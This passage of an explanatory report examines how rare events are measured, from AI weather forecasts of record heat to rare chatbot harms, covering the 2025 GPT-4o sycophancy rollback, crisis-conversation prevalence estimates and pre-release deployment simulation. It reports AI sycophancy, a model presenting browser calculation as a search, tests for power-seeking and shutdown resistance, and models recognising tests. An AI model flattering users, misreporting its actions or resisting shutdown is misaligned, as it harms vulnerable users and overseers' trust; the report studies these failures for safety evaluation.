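| Heat (°C) | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES analysis | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES analysis | 1.01 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

For heat and cold, the AI models all beat HRES when judged against ERA5 and all lose to it when judged against the HRES analysis. If each model is judged against its own dataset, HRES appears to win on heat by 1.16 to 1.42. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the everyday versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using only the HRES analysis, and HRES won again. Based on the table, the result for temperature might have been the opposite with ERA5.

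The choice of dataset explains less about the wind results, where HRES had the lowest error on observed records in both ERA5 and the HRES analysis. But scoring only observed records favors models that predict too many, and HRES predicted 4,438 wind records, compared with 2,676 in ERA5. When HRES and an AI model both predicted a wind record, the AI model was more accurate according to ERA5. The HRES analysis contains 5,096 wind records, so by that standard HRES predicted slightly too few and GraphCast, with 1,210, far too few.

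The results for AI ensembles also depend on the dataset used to score them. WeatherNext 2 was trained first on ERA5 and then on the HRES analysis, and its advantage on record heat largely disappeared when Wessel and colleagues scored it against ERA5. In that comparison, its Brier score for records three days ahead was worse than the physics-based ensemble's. An older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did best against ERA5 and worst against the HRES analysis.

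Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both reconstructions use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. This is the strongest evidence that AI ensembles forecast record heat better, but both kinds of model missed many records. About half the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of the physics-based one.

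### Local records and weather never seen anywhere

The studies of 2026 have not settled whether AI models can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data. A temperature that breaks the record in Brussels may be normal in Madrid, and global training data include many such days. A model could therefore forecast local records well and still fail in the way Sun and colleagues found when they removed strong cyclones from the training data for every region. Wessel and colleagues say that limits to extrapolation may exist but do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than physics-based ones.

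Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers behind the cyclone experiment, still doubts that AI models can reliably predict events absent from their training data. He told Smart Cities Dive in April 2026 that the models are "not magical", and his team is working on combining them with physics-based simulations.

AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have since improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. The two designed for everyday use improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model whose training data includes a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at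 least a day later. But a model trained on past cyclones does not have to extrapolate as far as the one Sun and colleagues trained without them.

The evidence on storms outside the tropics is more limited. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* studied a series of storms that hit the UK in February 2020. It compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with the mean of the physics-based ensemble, which is a fairer comparison than a single run because all three estimate an average. The AI models matched or beat the ensemble mean on surface wind, but both kinds of forecast tended to underestimate the storms, especially more than five to seven days ahead.

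The large counts of records also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each of the October studies of AI ensembles covers a single year, and one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells on several days. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the 55% to 62% advantage on the most extreme heat is based on only 28 record-breaking cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. They also warn that part of this advantage may reflect differences between ERA5 and the physics-based model's own climate, because ERA5 supplied both the old records and the AI models' training data.

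## Rare harms in chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people

Unlike weather forecasters, who can check a forecast the next day, the developers of a chatbot have no record of whom its answers helped or harmed. They judge a new version by test questions and by whether users like it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that did well on both measures. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear.

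### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

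Before release, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the developer compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process contained no test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on the good scores and released the model despite the testers' unease.

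The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on a test that also relies on their immediate reactions.

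Splitting the ratings by subgroup might not have helped either, because someone whose delusion the chatbot confirmed may well have given it a thumbs-up. The subgroup would also have been tiny. OpenAI has not published the size of its A/B test, but it later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. If all seven had switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would have fallen by 0.07 percentage points.

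Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concludes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators searched real conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

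### From test prompts to a billion queries

Even a test that measures the right behaviour can be too small to detect rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while chatbots answer billions a day. If a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, or about 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Lowering that limit to 1,000 failures in a billion would take three million test prompts without a failure. These limits apply only if the test prompts resemble what users type.

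OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often such conversations occur. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using about 800 million weekly users from Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026).

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
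|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The second row also uses two definitions: the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. As with sepsis alerts, the rate depends on the unit counted. Psychosis or mania looks seven times as common per user as per message because one worrying message is enough to count a user for the whole week.

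These figures describe users' condition but don't show that the chatbot caused it or answered badly. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis, and wrote that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates from a year earlier.

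The resemblance to OpenAI's 0.01% is a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure is a share of messages, from people who may have no diagnosis, while this one is a share of patients over more than three years. Bergson and colleagues also describe their denominator in two ways, as patients receiving mental health care and as patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. The second group is much smaller, so the same 28 cases would be a larger share of it. The count itself is probably too low, because it includes a patient only if a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down.

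### Counting rare conversations with an imperfect classifier

Nobody can read a billion messages, so developers use a classifier to flag the relevant ones. Suppose 0.1% of conversations show signs of a crisis, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. The following table shows how it would classify a million conversations.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
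| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 85% of the flags are false, and treating the share of flagged conversations as the prevalence would give 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The post does not give the recall or false positive rate of OpenAI's detection system. For a behaviour found in 0.01% of messages, a false positive rate of 0.01% would double the apparent rate.

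The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. If q is the share of cases flagged, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then q = rπ + f(1 − π), where π is the true prevalence. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, which is correct.

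When events are rare, the formula is very sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the analyst assumes a false positive rate of 0.4% when it is really 0.5%, the corrected prevalence is 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the analyst assumes 0.6%, the corrected prevalence is negative. An error in recall matters much less. Assuming a recall of 80% when it is really 90% gives a corrected prevalence of 0.11%.

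Estimating the false positive rate precisely enough takes many labelled conversations. With 10,000 that show no crisis, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from below zero to 0.25%. Reducing the margin to 0.02 points would take about 480,000. The rate can also change over time. If it fell from 0.5% to 0.4% because users had changed topics, the number of flags would drop by 17%, and a company might wrongly report that crises had become less common.

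Checking a sample of the flagged conversations gives a more stable estimate and doesn't require knowing the false positive rate. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations chosen at random, they should find about 153 real crises. Multiplying that 15.3% by the share of all conversations flagged gives a rate of detected crises of 0.09%, with a margin of about 0.013 points. The estimate leaves out crises the classifier missed, which are hard to count because they make up only one in 10,000 unflagged conversations.

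Statistical methods can combine a classifier's output with a labelled sample, but only if every document has a known chance of being selected for labelling (Silcock and Löwe, 2026, *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*). Such a sample takes a lot of labelling when the target is rare, and reviewers' time is limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

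Even expert labels are uncertain. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to learn more from a test in which nothing went wrong. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today might succeed on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and they forecast how high this probability will go among many more queries than they tested. The method has four steps:

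1. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability p by generating many answers. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.
2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, where "share" is the share of queries that score at least as high.
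4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which the line is approximately straight.

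Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Share of queries | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability at least | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| | measured | measured | forecast | forecast | forecast |

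Small differences in the measured values can change the forecast a lot. If the second value had been 0.2%, the forecast for one query in a million would have been 15%. The method uses ten points instead of two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that its forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

Many low probabilities can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

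To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 others, using four versions of Claude from 2024. To test forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, they simulated up to 500,000 queries. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

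| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but a factor of 50 is a large error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method also made the more dangerous error less often, underestimating the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

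Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which is easy to calculate but excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers generated hundreds of answers per query and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They predicted whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers, and were right in 75% of cases.

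They also tried the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned the model roles in areas such as sales or medicine. They used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would seek power or resist being shut down. When no instructions in the test sample made the bad choice more likely than not, the method's forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline.

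The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones takes six. In the experiments, the test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. Assuming this is risky when the population is mixed. If one query in 10,000 is in a language that the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the line will be fitted only to queries in other languages.

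### Hard test sets and samples of real traffic

Developers can find more failures by choosing prompts that are likely to cause them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on test sets built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's October post compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on over 1,000 hard conversations in each area, and estimates how much bad answers declined in real use.

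| | Mental health | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers on hard tests, August | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good answers on hard tests, October | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in bad answers on hard tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in bad answers in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

The August model's 27% is its score on a hard test, not the share of all mental health conversations it handled well. The comparison between versions may also be biased. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, but on mostly different ones. On a test containing only the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 99%, even though they are equally safe. This bias may help explain why two of the three areas improved less in real use than on the hard tests.

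The estimates from real use indicate that the improvement was genuine, but OpenAI published only the relative fall in bad answers, not the rate. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, that would be 5,600 people, and at 10% it would be 56,000.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that lets the model consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation or from previous conversations. Safe responses in long, deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but OpenAI gave no new rate for real traffic. Counting messages one at a time can also miss risks, because a request may look harmless unless the evaluator knows what the user wrote the day before.

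Outside testers also rely on chosen cases. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Tests like these can show that a failure is possible and worth fixing, but not how many teenagers encounter it.

We can estimate the failure rate from a random sample of real conversations, but the sample will contain few failures. If a model fails in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Estimating the rate to within about 20% either way would take around 100 failures, or ten million conversations.

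### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers normally see real traffic for a model only after releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI simulates that traffic beforehand. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

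OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least that factor, replaying traffic predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while hard prompts on the same categories did so 54% of the time. This is strong evidence that hard tests predict rates in real use poorly.

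The forecasts did less well against a simpler rule, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The researchers had planned this comparison for GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), partly because many rates had hardly changed. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and replaying traffic gave the better forecast in eight of those. The researchers had fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, though the forecasts included a technical change made after the model's release.

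Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. Much of this correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are more common than others, just as differences between group means can raise R². A forecast of no change from the previous model would probably also have correlated highly with the actual rates.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An automated search of replayed conversations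 would have caught the same behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but this is only one example of a fairly common behaviour.

Replaying traffic also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

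A forecast can match the measured rate of harm even when both are wrong. Because the same graders score both the replayed and the real conversations, their false positives appear on both sides. If a grader wrongly flags 10 replies in 100,000 and real misbehaviour occurs in one, the forecast and the measured rate will both be about 11 in 100,000. The method also replays one reply at a time, so it does not capture how a user reacts to a flattering answer over the next 50 messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

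OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for this in the calculation. Suppose that 100 million conversations would produce ten failures, nine of them in a million conversations that a classifier marks as risky. Replaying that million would reveal about nine failures, while replaying a random million would reveal 0.1 on average. But if a random million of the other 99 million conversations showed no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 300 failures in those 99 million.

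### Differences between users

An overall failure rate can hide large differences between languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research showing that models are more likely to produce unsafe content, and worse at following instructions, in languages with little training data. Other studies it cites found that models failed at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved in standard English. Models also did worse on messages in Indian languages when users typed them in the Latin alphabet, even when the models seemed to understand what the user meant.

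Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's conversations are in one language, and the chatbot fails ten times as often in that language as in the others. The overall failure rate would be only 4.5% higher than if the language were as safe as the rest. A sample of 1.3 million conversations would include about 6,500 in that language. With a failure rate of ten in 100,000, those 6,500 would probably contain one failure or none.

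The classifier that counts the failures may also work less well for some groups. Silcock and Löwe trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a set of comments. They began with examples aimed only at Muslims, then let different algorithms choose which further comments to label. The classifier found 2% of the hate speech against other religions with one common algorithm and 55% with another. Overall scores such as F1 did not show these differences. A detector of suicidal intent that starts from a few explicit phrases could miss people who express themselves differently, and the prevalence it reports would then exclude them.

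Vulnerability differs between people who speak the same language. In the Vanderbilt records, 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned neutral uses of AI, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in early psychosis may be particularly vulnerable. Their records can't establish that the chatbot made anyone ill, and clinicians may ask more about recent habits when a patient first becomes psychotic.

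They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers 57% of the months they studied, and ChatGPT was gaining users throughout, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to encourage delusions. If they are right, a test that sends the same short prompts to every model will miss much of the risk, because it leaves out the user's vulnerability and pattern of use.

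In March 2025, before the GPT-4o update, a study by OpenAI and MIT reported troubling findings about heavy users, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some OpenAI employees considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.
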